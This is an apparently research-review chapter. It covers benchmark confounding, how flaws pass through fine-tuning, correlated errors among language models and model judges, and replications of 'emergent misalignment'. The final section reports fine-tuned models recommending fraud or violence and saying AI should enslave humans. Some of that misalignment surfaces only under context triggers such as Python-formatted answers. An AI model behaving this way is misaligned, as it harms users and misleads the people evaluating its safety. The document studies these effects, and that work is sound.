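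König and colleagues explain why it can be misleading to credit new architectures with the improvements seen in newer models. Newer model families need much less computation to reach a given benchmark score, but developers changed their training data over the same years, and there is evidence that they increasingly chose data that resemble the benchmarks. Release date is therefore a confounder, something related to both the supposed cause and the result. Collecting more models doesn't help if the newer architectures always come with newer data.

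The figures from Burgert and colleagues show how large the error can be. Let s(A, M) be the percentage of its accuracy that a network with architecture A and training methods M keeps when its picture is cut up and shuffled. Comparing the ViT transformer with the older ResNet-50 gives a difference of 64 − 28 = 36 points. The ResNet-50 with newer training makes it possible to split this into two parts:

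s(ViT, new) − s(ResNet, old) = [s(ViT, new) − s(ResNet, new)] + [s(ResNet, new) − s(ResNet, old)].

The change in architecture accounts for 2 points of the improvement and the change in training for 34. Someone who compared only the first and last models would have credited all of it to the transformer. The split is approximate, because the ViT has more than three times as many parameters as the newer ResNet-50 and wasn't trained in exactly the same way.

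The effects of architecture and training can't always be added together. In the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues, CLIP's vision transformer did very well on altered pictures, but a ResNet-50 that they trained with CLIP's method did very badly, so the benefit depended on the combination of architecture and training.

For language models, one partial remedy is to give old and new models the same fine-tuning before testing them. König and colleagues describe a study by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues that did this and found that training on the test task accounted for much of the apparent progress in efficiency. But fine-tuning also changes what the test measures, from what a model can already do to how well it adapts to the task.

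### Repaired scores and lasting flaws

Confounding by training data is also a problem for Bowman's argument, because a higher score on an old test may mean either that the flaw has gone or only that newer models have had more practice with that kind of question. Bowman partly concedes this, writing that disappointment usually follows impressive benchmark numbers, so it is rational to be sceptical of new ones. There is no sign that BERT or XLNet had trained on Jia and Liang's altered passages, so their better scores probably reflect real progress. But those passages test only one way of misleading a model. Eight years later, Gema and colleagues could still mislead leading models with irrelevant sentences, even on a question as simple as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange.

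A model can also score highly and still have flaws the test doesn't measure. The fine-tuned BERT models that D'Amour and colleagues tested on pronouns all scored about 96%, but they differed widely in how much they relied on gender stereotypes. DeBERTa got the same score on a different pronoun test. Its result shows that not all similar models share BERT's failure on Winograd questions, but it doesn't show that DeBERTa was free of BERT's other flaws.

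Models from late 2026 still sometimes fail one version of an easy question while answering other versions correctly, as GPT-4 did with the puzzle about Alice's brother. In tests by Kelly and colleagues, the most consistent model, GPT-6.2 Astra, got all 16 tries at a group of related questions right only 92.4% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2 did so 73.7% of the time.

We can't tell from these numbers how much the weakness has shrunk since GPT-4, because the questions are different and Kelly and colleagues chose theirs to expose failures. Measuring the change would require giving the old and new models the same new questions, which none of the models could have seen in training.

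## Why related models share flaws

Several models can share a flaw because developers built them from the same pre-trained model or trained them separately on similar data. Testing several such models therefore provides less evidence about untested models than testing the same number of unrelated ones.

### How fine-tuning passes on a flaw

Few developers train a specialised model from scratch. In *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe a developer who wants to recognise 200 species of bird and starts with a public network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Fine-tuning on bird photographs changes the parameters that help to distinguish birds, but there are too few photographs to change the others much. Most of the original network stays the same, so pictures that cause errors in it will probably cause errors in the bird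 classifier too. Qi and colleagues call this defect inheritance.

Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain the mechanism with a very simple classifier. It multiplies each feature of a picture by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability p. Training on a picture whose correct label is y, either 0 or 1, changes the weight of feature j by

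−η(p − y)xⱼ,

where xⱼ is the strength of the feature in that picture and η sets the size of the step. If no fine-tuning picture contains the feature, xⱼ is always zero and the weight never changes. A classifier that had learned to associate yellow circles with tennis balls would keep that association, however long a developer fine-tuned it on pictures without yellow circles. In a deep network each parameter affects many features, so fine-tuning might weaken the association by accident.

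Salman and colleagues found that a flaw from pre-training often survives fine-tuning in deep networks. They fine-tuned a network pre-trained on ImageNet to sort the small pictures in CIFAR-10, then pasted yellow circles onto the test pictures. The circles skewed the network's answers towards certain categories. They had no such effect on a network trained from scratch on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, so the weakness must have come from the pre-training.

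Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-robustness*, made a similar comparison on seven datasets, using barely visible changes to pictures. Pre-training usually improved accuracy on ordinary pictures, for example from 61% to 90% on photographs of pets, but it made the networks easier to mislead on all seven datasets. Changes designed to mislead the pre-trained network also misled the networks fine-tuned from it, but had little effect on networks trained from scratch.

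Qi and colleagues tested the explanation by removing the parameters that the new task didn't need, about 90% of the total on average. Networks fine-tuned from the remaining parameters inherited 57% fewer defects, so the unneeded parameters seem to carry many of the inherited flaws, but not all.

### When inheritance is strong or weak

Some developers save time by retraining only the last layer of a network and freezing the rest. Salman and colleagues found that flaws carried over less when they retrained every layer. Zhang and colleagues found the same, and also found that flaws carried over less in larger networks and in tasks whose pictures were more like those in ImageNet.

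The fine-tuning data also matter. Salman and colleagues planted a misleading marker in the pre-training pictures, then spread it evenly across the categories in the fine-tuning pictures so that it no longer predicted the category. This corrected the flaw when all layers could change, but not fully when most were frozen.

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied gender bias in networks that describe faces. They pre-trained one network to tell men from women, and three others on less gendered tasks such as spotting hats. They fine-tuned all four on 1,024 photographs for each of 11 new tasks, such as detecting earrings or bags under the eyes. They measured bias as the difference between women and men in how often the network reported a feature that wasn't there. On four of the 11 tasks, the network pre-trained on gender ended up more biased than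 any of the others.

Fine-tuned models inherited more of the bias when the feature was closely correlated with gender in the fine-tuning photographs, and when it was harder to see than gender. They inherited less with more data: the choice of pre-trained network stopped mattering at about 500 photographs for earrings and about 4,000 for bags under the eyes. Changing the gender balance of the fine-tuning photographs could cut the bias almost in half without reducing accuracy. So a flaw in a pre-trained model is a good reason to test the models built from it, especially if their developers had little data, but it doesn't show that they all have the flaw.

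### Whether language models inherit social bias

In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) found that bias in word embeddings didn't reliably predict bias in the systems that used them. Word embeddings are the lists of numbers that older language systems use to represent words. In a biased set, male words are closer to words about careers and female words are closer to words about family. The researchers made embeddings more or less biased and used them in hundreds of systems that worked out whom a pronoun refers to or detected hate speech, in English or Spanish. In most conditions, the correlation between bias in the embeddings and bias in the finished systems was absent or negative. Many researchers have assumed that the stereotypes they measure inside language systems would reappear in applications.

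Word embeddings are much simpler than pre-trained language models, because they give a word the same numbers in every sentence. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on identifying people's occupations from online biographies and on detecting rude or toxic comments on Wikipedia. Bias before fine-tuning was correlated with bias afterwards, at 0.43 for the biographies and 0.59 for the comments, so the fine-tuned models seem to have inherited bias from the pre-trained ones.

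However, changing the bias of the pre-trained model made little difference to the fine-tuned one. The classifier was about 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon from a man's biography as from a woman's, however strongly the researchers had applied a method for removing bias before fine-tuning. Even a version with no pre-training had nearly the same pattern of bias across occupations (correlation 0.93). The correlation was lower for the comments, at 0.64, so pre-training had more influence there.

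Steed and colleagues found that the fine-tuning data explained most of the original correlation. RoBERTa's pre-training texts and the biographies come largely from the internet and contain the same stereotypes, so a model can learn the same bias twice. But balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation hardly changed the pre-trained model's bias. These numbers are only a rough measure of the stereotypes in a text, because the text may also describe men and women differently.

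RoBERTa was also fine-tuned on over 400,000 biographies and almost 130,000 comments. Wang and Russakovsky's results suggest that inheritance should be weak with so many examples, although they studied pictures. A developer with only a few hundred examples might find stronger inheritance.

The correlations were also weak because researchers often measured different things before and after. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) re-analyzed Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues' experiment using matching words for both measurements, and found moderate to high correlations for pronouns but still little or none for hate speech. In *Choose Your Lenses* (2022), a strong correlation disappeared when the researchers measured the pre-trained model's bias on a different dataset.

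### Later tests on larger models

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) used one measure throughout and reached the opposite conclusion. It tested autoregressive models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on sentences about occupations. A model's gender bias when predicting the next word correlated at 0.94 or higher with its bias when answering a question. This comparison involved no further training, so nothing could have overwritten the bias. The paper's comparison of pre-trained models with versions fine-tuned to follow instructions is a fairer test of inheritance, and there the correlation was above 0.98 for two model families.

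These correlations show that the pattern of bias across occupations stayed the same, but the amount can change. In Llama 3 70B, the average difference between male and female pronouns fell from 22% to 10% when the researchers asked the model a question instead of measuring its word predictions.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tested whether models' cognitive biases come from pre-training or fine-tuning. They fine-tuned two pre-trained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for each combination. Then they measured 32 biases, such as choosing a higher number after reading an irrelevant high number. Models with the same pre-trained parent had more similar biases than models fine-tuned on the same instructions, which suggests that the biases come mainly from pre-training.

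OLMo and T5 also differ in size and architecture, so their pre-training data may not be the only reason. The researchers used a fine-tuning method that adjusts relatively few parameters, which could exaggerate the parent model's influence. But they found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fully fine-tuned.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, add that biases that survive rewording are more often inherited from the pre-trained model. Asked to choose a random popular butterfly, a fine-tuned version of Olmo-3-7B named the monarch 30 times out of 30, and it also did so in 93% of 30 everyday situations, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Asked for a random number, it usually said 42, but in everyday situations it said 42 only 13% of the time. Across thousands of such questions, the most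 persistent favourites matched the pre-trained model's favourite 62% of the time, compared with 21% for the least persistent.

The same study measured how often each kind of bias occurred at different stages of training. The share of questions with a persistent favourite rose only from 9.8% in the pre-trained model to 12.6% in the final one, while the share with a favourite that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%. As with RoBERTa, a match doesn't prove inheritance, because the fine-tuning texts may also mention monarchs more often than other butterflies.

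Fine-tuning can also turn a rare flaw into a common one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) measured how often a misleading cue in the prompt makes models abandon an answer they know. The rate rose from 5.3% in a pre-trained model to 57.7% after fine-tuning on example answers. Models built from different pre-trained models might therefore share this flaw if their developers fine-tuned them in similar ways.

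### Shared errors without a shared parent

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake, whether or not they are related. They used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, one run by Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and the other, called HELM, by Stanford. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer:

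| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher between two models from the same company and 7.6 points higher between two with the same basic architecture. On HELM, sharing a company added only 2.2 points. But even models of average accuracy from different developers agreed far more often than chance, so shared developers and architectures explain only a small part of the agreement.

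Accuracy affected agreement more on HELM than on the Hugging Face leaderboard. Adding up the effects in Kim and colleagues' analysis shows that two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed more often than two average models, by about 13.5 points on HELM and 5 points on the Hugging Face leaderboard. So as models improve, their remaining errors may become more alike, even when the models come from different companies.

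Some of this agreement may have harmless causes. The chance figures assume that all wrong answers are equally tempting, but exam writers often include one that many people would choose. If the answer key contains mistakes, accurate models will also agree on right answers that are marked wrong. That could explain part of the effect of accuracy.

Shared errors matter even when each user relies on only one model. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each picked a language model at random to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the employers had picked interviewees at random, it would have been 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. Some of the rejected applicants were presumably unsuitable, so not all of these rejections were errors.

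*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports even closer agreement in forecasting. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and they changed little when Spiro left out questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro concludes that the three models behave like a single forecaster with some noise.

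That conclusion is too strong, because of how the study defines an error. It is the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Both models' errors therefore contain the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose a share b of the events happen, and two people ignore the questions and write down unrelated random numbers with a standard deviation of s. The correlation between their errors is

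b(1 − b) / [b(1 − b) + s²].

If half the events happen and s is 0.15, this comes to 0.92. Spiro's correlations alone therefore can't show that the models share a flaw. The study has more direct evidence of one, since all three models overestimated the probability of events by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

### The effective number of models

Correlated errors reduce how much a study learns from each extra model. Suppose a study measures a flaw in n models, each result has variance σ², and every pair of results has correlation r. The variance of their average is

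(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r].

With independent models it would be σ²/n. The effective number of models is the number of independent ones whose average would be equally precise:

n_eff = n / [1 + (n − 1)r].

Ten models with r = 0.5 have an effective number of 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more models hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 2 here. This correction applies to claims about models in general. If all ten tested models have a flaw, the users of all ten are affected, however closely related the models are.

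The agreement rates from the two leaderboards are not values of r and don't belong in this formula. They show how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas r depends on how often they are wrong on the same questions. If models 1 and 2 are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and both are wrong with probability p₁₂, then

r = (p₁₂ − p₁p₂) / √[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)].

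Suppose two models each get 40% of questions wrong and both are wrong on 16%. Their errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), because 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. But if each question has one wrong answer that both models give whenever they are wrong, their agreement rate on the questions both get wrong is 100%. Two models that fail on exactly the same questions have r = 1, but if each picks at random among three wrong answers, they agree only a third of the time.

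Several studies have measured r directly for language models that grade text or compare answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models from seven families had an average r of 0.39, which made them equivalent to only 2.2 independent models. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such question. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer and deliberately included many questions on which people disagreed, so some of these shared errors may be reasonable minority opinions.

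Using different model families helps, but perhaps not much. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labelling for online shops, used 21 AI judges and found an average r of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. Applied to ten models, those values give:

| Ten models from | Average r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| one family | 0.53 | 1.7 |
| two families, five from each | 0.42 | 2.1 |
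| ten families | 0.34 | 2.5 |

The value of r depends on the task. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that judges from the same family made more similar errors than judges from different families on one dataset, but slightly less similar errors on another. On RewardBench, a test in which judges choose the better of two answers, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time. Although they come from three companies, their average r was 0.56, so together they provided as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

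Leading models correlated much less with small open-weight ones (r = 0.07). Adding five small models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. When testing how widespread a flaw is, adding a few models of different strengths may therefore provide more information than adding another leading model. But a small model may fail only because it is weak, so its failures are little evidence about the leading models. More independence also didn't always improve judgement. On RewardBench, the majority vote of all 11 models was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models from different companies.

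### When the judge shares the flaw

If a language model judge has to work out the correct answer itself, it will accept any mistake it would have made too. A judge that miscounts the Rs in "strawberry" will approve the same wrong count from another model, and the study will miss the flaw.

Suppose the judge answers every question and marks the tested model right whenever the two agree. If g is the probability that they agree when both are wrong, then

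measured accuracy = P(both right) + g × P(both wrong).

A judge might be right on 80% of questions and the model it tests on 70%, with both right on 65% and both wrong on 15%. The judge marks the model's answer correct whenever it matches the judge's own, including when both give the same wrong answer, which happens on a share g of the questions both get wrong. If g is 0.6, the average on HELM, the model's measured accuracy is 65 + 0.6 × 15 = 74%, which is 4 points too high. If the two are so closely related that g is 0.97, measured accuracy rises to almost 80%, and the model's error rate appears nearly a third lower than it is.

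A judge can also make a good model look worse than it is. If the two models swap roles, the tested model is right on 80% of questions, but with g at 0.6 its measured accuracy is still 74%. The judge marks some of the tested model's correct answers wrong, and a researcher could mistake the judge's flaw for a flaw in the tested model.

Kim and colleagues found that, on HELM, judge models overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and underrated stronger ones. Because a judge's error differs between models, using the same judge to compare two models doesn't cancel it out.

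A panel of judges reduces the problem only if its members make different mistakes. Treating their votes as independent can also make a result look more certain than it is. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of 100 questions, each with votes from ten judges, and compared two sets of answers. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they counted all 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52% when they counted each question once.

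Kim and colleagues recommend checking the judge against known correct answers separately for each model it grades. Giving the judge the correct answers, as Hua and colleagues did, makes shared mistakes much less likely. Letter counting doesn't require an AI judge, because a short program can count the letters correctly.

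## Emergent misalignment tested across datasets and model families

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples also behaves harmfully when asked unrelated questions. Jan Betley and colleagues first reported it in February 2025. Researchers have since repeated the experiment with other training data, models, questions and scoring methods, and some of the original conclusions have held up much better than others.

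### The first experiment

According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment by accident. They had fine-tuned models to write insecure code and wanted to know whether the models could describe what they had learned. When one model rated its alignment with human values at 40 out of 100, the researchers began asking it questions unrelated to code.

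The training data consisted of 6,000 requests for code, each answered with insecure code and no warning about it. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* names the two main models as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model. After fine-tuning, the models sometimes recommended fraud or violence to people who wanted to make money quickly, and wrote that AI should enslave humans.

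Another language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight open-ended questions and 5.9% of the time on a set of 48. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that Betley and colleagues had fixed the set of 48 in advance but picked the eight afterwards because they elicited interesting behaviour. The lower figure is therefore the better guide to how often the flaw appears, although many later studies have used the eight questions.

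The rates also differed between models. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave misaligned answers less often than GPT-4o, and GPT-4o mini gave none unless the question asked for code. Three comparisons helped to narrow down the cause:

- Models fine-tuned on secure answers to the same requests showed no misalignment, so training on code was not enough to cause it.
- Models fine-tuned on the same insecure answers showed none either if the user had asked for insecure code for educational purposes.
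- Jailbroken models, which the researchers had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, did so more often than the insecure-code models but gave fewer harmful answers to innocent questions.

Betley and colleagues inferred from the educational version that the apparent intention behind the code mattered. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026), by a team that includes several of the original researchers, later reported an exception. The team fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational data and got almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. When they added wording about preparing materials for a class, which resembled the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. GPT-4o gave only 0.3% under the same conditions. The harmless explanation therefore prevented the flaw in GPT-4o but partly hid it in GPT-4.1.

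### Other kinds of bad data

Insecure code was a fairly weak trigger for emergent misalignment. Turner and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for dangerous sports. Quanta Magazine reports that these models gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and were more coherent than the ones trained on code. Coherence matters because fine-tuning can damage a model so badly that it writes nonsense, which a judge may mistake for misalignment.

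Turner and colleagues found emergent misalignment in several model families and sizes. It appeared even when they froze the original network and trained only a rank-1 adapter, a very small set of extra parameters. Most later studies also train adapters, though usually larger ones.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then tested wrong advice in eight subjects, including law, car maintenance and mathematics. They fine-tuned GPT-4o three times on each dataset. Wrong advice in every subject caused broad misalignment, and correct advice did not. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones. The effect also appeared when they trained the reasoning model o3-mini by rewarding wrong answers instead of giving it examples to copy.

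Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version. An Alignment Forum post, *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned*, argues that fine-tuning only removes the controls OpenAI had added, but that can't fully explain this result or the difference between the insecure-code models and the jailbroken ones.

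Nearly all the harmful data came from language models that researchers had told to give bad answers. Results for human-written text are less clear. Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from such text only when the fine-tuned model was slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used answers to chemistry questions from an online forum. Downvoted answers caused more misalignment than upvoted ones, but both caused some.

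Harmless but unusual data can have a similar effect. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular tastes in art and music, after which 5.9% of its coherent answers were misaligned. Fine-tuning on toilet humour produced a rate of 4.5%. The 5.9% rate happens to match GPT-4o's after fine-tuning on insecure code, though the models and scoring were different. Studies of harmful data should therefore include a comparison with harmless data that is equally unlike the model's earlier training data.

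### Other models

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how widely the original result holds. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models from four families on insecure code, and fine-tuned each again on secure code for comparison. The models then completed 240 neutral sentences, and a judge scored the results from 0 to 10 for alignment. GPT-4o became misaligned, as before. Each open-weight model had two training runs with different seeds, and only five showed a statistically significant effect in either. The table gives the number of points by which the insecure-code version scored lower:

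| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

As with the 100 copies of BERT, the result could depend on the seed. With insecure code, only the first two models showed a significant effect both times, so Schreiber and Goldstein call the flaw "far from universal". When they switched to reckless medical advice, all 12 models became misaligned. This is partly expected, because many of the sentences concern safety and harm, which are close to the subject of the training data.

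Larger models were more susceptible to emergent misalignment. Model size correlated with the effect at 0.67 for code and 0.90 for medical advice. The code correlation depends mainly on a few models with about 200 billion parameters or more, including GPT-4o, whose size is an outside estimate. Betley and colleagues had also found the effect in a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, so there is no firm size below which a model is safe.

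Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets and tested them on 3,202 questions about eight behaviours, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out questions on the same subject as the training data. If r₀ is the share of misaligned answers before fine-tuning and r₁ the share afterwards, their measure is

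Δ = (r₁ − r₀) / (1 − r₀).

A value of 0 means no change, and 1 means every answer became misaligned. The average over all datasets and behaviours ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, had the second-highest average, 0.306. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because Domingues and colleagues tested no models above 70 billion parameters.

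The results at both extremes need cautious interpretation. Ministral also lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect reduced ability rather than a change in behaviour. Qwen3.8-27B's near-zero result may be due to the method. The model uses ordinary attention in only 16 of its 64 layers, and the adapter left the corresponding parts of the other 48 unchanged, so Domingues and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have had less effect on it. They also trained each combination only once, which is a serious limitation given how much Llama's results varied between seeds.

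### Other questions and scoring rules

The reported rate of misalignment depends heavily on how researchers measure it. When Gupta and colleagues rescored the same answers with different judges and slightly different cut-offs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%. Differences of that size between two studies may therefore come from the scoring rather than the models. Some studies also use a judge from the same family as the tested model, so the two may share errors. Wang and colleagues graded versions of GPT-4o with GPT-4o, but they also checked samples by hand.

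A single rate can also fail to show the kind of harm. Domingues and colleagues asked all 104 of their fine-tuned models the original eight questions. The scores correlated fairly well with their broader measure (0.84), but the models fine-tuned on insecure code averaged zero on the eight questions even though their Δ for discrimination was 0.18. Among pairs of models with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour.

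The Δ measure also has a drawback, because the same score can represent different increases depending on the starting rate. Gemma-4-31B scored 0.425 for deception, its highest value by far, but models already gave deceptive answers to between 46% and 70% of these questions before fine-tuning. A Δ of 0.425 means a rise of 17 percentage points from a starting rate of 60%, compared with 42.5 points from zero.

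Whether a test finds the flaw can depend on how the prompt is worded. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful answers. It gave misaligned answers to the usual questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate rose to 25% when they told it to format its answers as text in the programming language Python. They also fine-tuned a model on recipes, 20% of which were for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. That model gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

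*Activation Oracles* (2025) reports fine-tuning two models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B, on three kinds of bad advice mixed with ordinary chat. Only one of the six combinations of model and advice showed significant misalignment on ten standard questions. The other five results are hard to interpret because the chat data may have prevented the flaw or limited it to questions that resemble the bad advice. Whether a test should include such questions depends on whether it is meant to measure how the model usually behaves or whether the model is safe, which is a matter of construct validity.

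### Where the harm spreads

Most early studies changed the subject of the training data but kept the same kind of request, usually for advice. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied both in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, combining three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, criticising and summarising). They fine-tuned a model on bad examples of each of the 12 combinations and tested it on all 12.

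Misalignment spread more strongly to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model fine-tuned on bad medical tutoring would be more likely to tutor badly in finance than to summarise medical texts badly. Misalignment also spread strongly between advice and tutoring, perhaps because both involve telling the user what to do. The main results are for Qwen2.5-14B, with supporting results for a Llama and an OLMo model.

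The comparison depends on which subjects and tasks the researchers chose, and medicine, finance and sport may be more alike than advice and summarising. So Askin and colleagues built an artificial language in which they could set how similar the subjects and tasks were, and trained a small network on it from scratch. Task similarity again mattered more than subject similarity. But "misaligned" here only meant giving a different valid answer, such as the first item in a sequence instead of the last. The experiment shows how a habit spreads, but not whether harmful content spreads the same way.

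Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, looked for a way to predict the spread before any harmful training. When a model reads a question, each layer of the network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Let h be the activations for a test question and c the average activations for the questions in the harmful dataset, both measured in the original model. The distance between them is

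d = 1 − (h · c) / (‖h‖ ‖c‖),

which is zero when the two lists point in the same direction. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models and had a judge score how evil their answers were to 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. They did this for 12 combinations of model and dataset, using Qwen, Gemma and OLMo models. The closer a question was to the training data, the worse the answers tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. In the original models, the correlation was only −0.07.

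That correlation probably overstates how well the method would predict the answer to a single question. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions, which removes much of the noise. They also reported the best layer for each combination, although many other layers gave clear correlations. Zhang and colleagues used a different method on individual questions with two Qwen models, and found that activations from before the harmful fine-tuning accounted for 20% to 50% of the variance in the later scores. Both methods therefore support the claim that the spread is partly predictable.

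Distance may also be a proxy for something simpler, which is how open-ended a question is. Open-ended questions leave more room for a harmful answer, and Li and colleagues found that these questions were closer to the training data for all three advice datasets. Askin and colleagues found more misalignment on questions that a judge had rated as leaving more room for it. But openness can't be the whole explanation, because open-ended questions weren't closer to the training data for insecure code.

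Li and colleagues also tested why bad advice causes more misalignment than bad code. They rewrote medical advice as small programs and insecure code as advice, keeping the content the same. The code versions caused less misalignment in every model and dataset they tried, by 52.5% on average. So some of the difference between the first experiment's results and those of Turner and colleagues comes from the format of the examples rather than how harmful they are.

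The internal cause may vary as well. Wang and colleagues found a pattern of activity that they call a "toxic persona" in all their misaligned versions of GPT-4o. Other researchers had reported that models fine-tuned on different bad data shift in nearly the same internal direction. Li and colleagues confirmed this in an OLMo model for medical and financial advice, where the similarity was 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but it was −0.04 between medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model made its misalignment worse, so a repair developed on one dataset could worsen misalignment caused by another.

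### Undoing the damage

Several studies found that training on a little good data reverses emergent misalignment. After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, Wang and colleagues needed only 200 harmless examples to stop its misaligned answers. Askin and colleagues found that good examples from almost any subject and task worked, even if they were unlike the bad ones.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, questioned how much such results mean. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe financial advice, then the risky advice again. The model became misaligned, recovered after about 40 safe examples and stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the second round could misalign the model again.

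Rao and colleagues write in their abstract that rapid realignment largely disappeared once they controlled for length. Their reported results support a narrower conclusion. The apparent immunity clearly disappeared, but the caption to the graph of the length-matched runs still refers to realignment. They also conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment as a whole is less robust than others have claimed, though they reproduced the basic effect themselves.

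The study is also narrower than most of the work it criticises. It uses one model and mainly one dataset, and measures misalignment with the original eight questions. It mentions similar trends for medical advice without giving figures, and reports no repeat runs with other seeds. Answer length is a plausible problem for other studies of realignment and is easy to check, but this experiment doesn't show how many of them it affects.

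Dubiński and colleagues provide better evidence that realignment can be incomplete. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary helpful answers, using three seeds. The resulting models gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual questions. But when they were instructed to answer in Python format, 0.41% of their answers were still misaligned, compared with none from the original model. The usual test would not have detected this small remainder.

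Another proposed remedy is to stop training early. In five of the seven insecure-code training runs where Schreiber and Goldstein found misalignment, the model had learned at least 90% of the coding task before any misalignment appeared. They conclude that emergent misalignment is an avoidable result of training for too long. But with medical advice, no model learned that much of the task before becoming misaligned, so the remedy doesn't extend to the kind of data that causes misalignment most reliably.

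### Which findings have held up

The table shows how widely researchers have tested each of the main findings.

| Finding | Across datasets | Across model families | Across measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow harmful training can cause harmful answers elsewhere | Yes, with code and many kinds of advice | Yes, though some models show little or no effect | Yes, but the rate varies widely |
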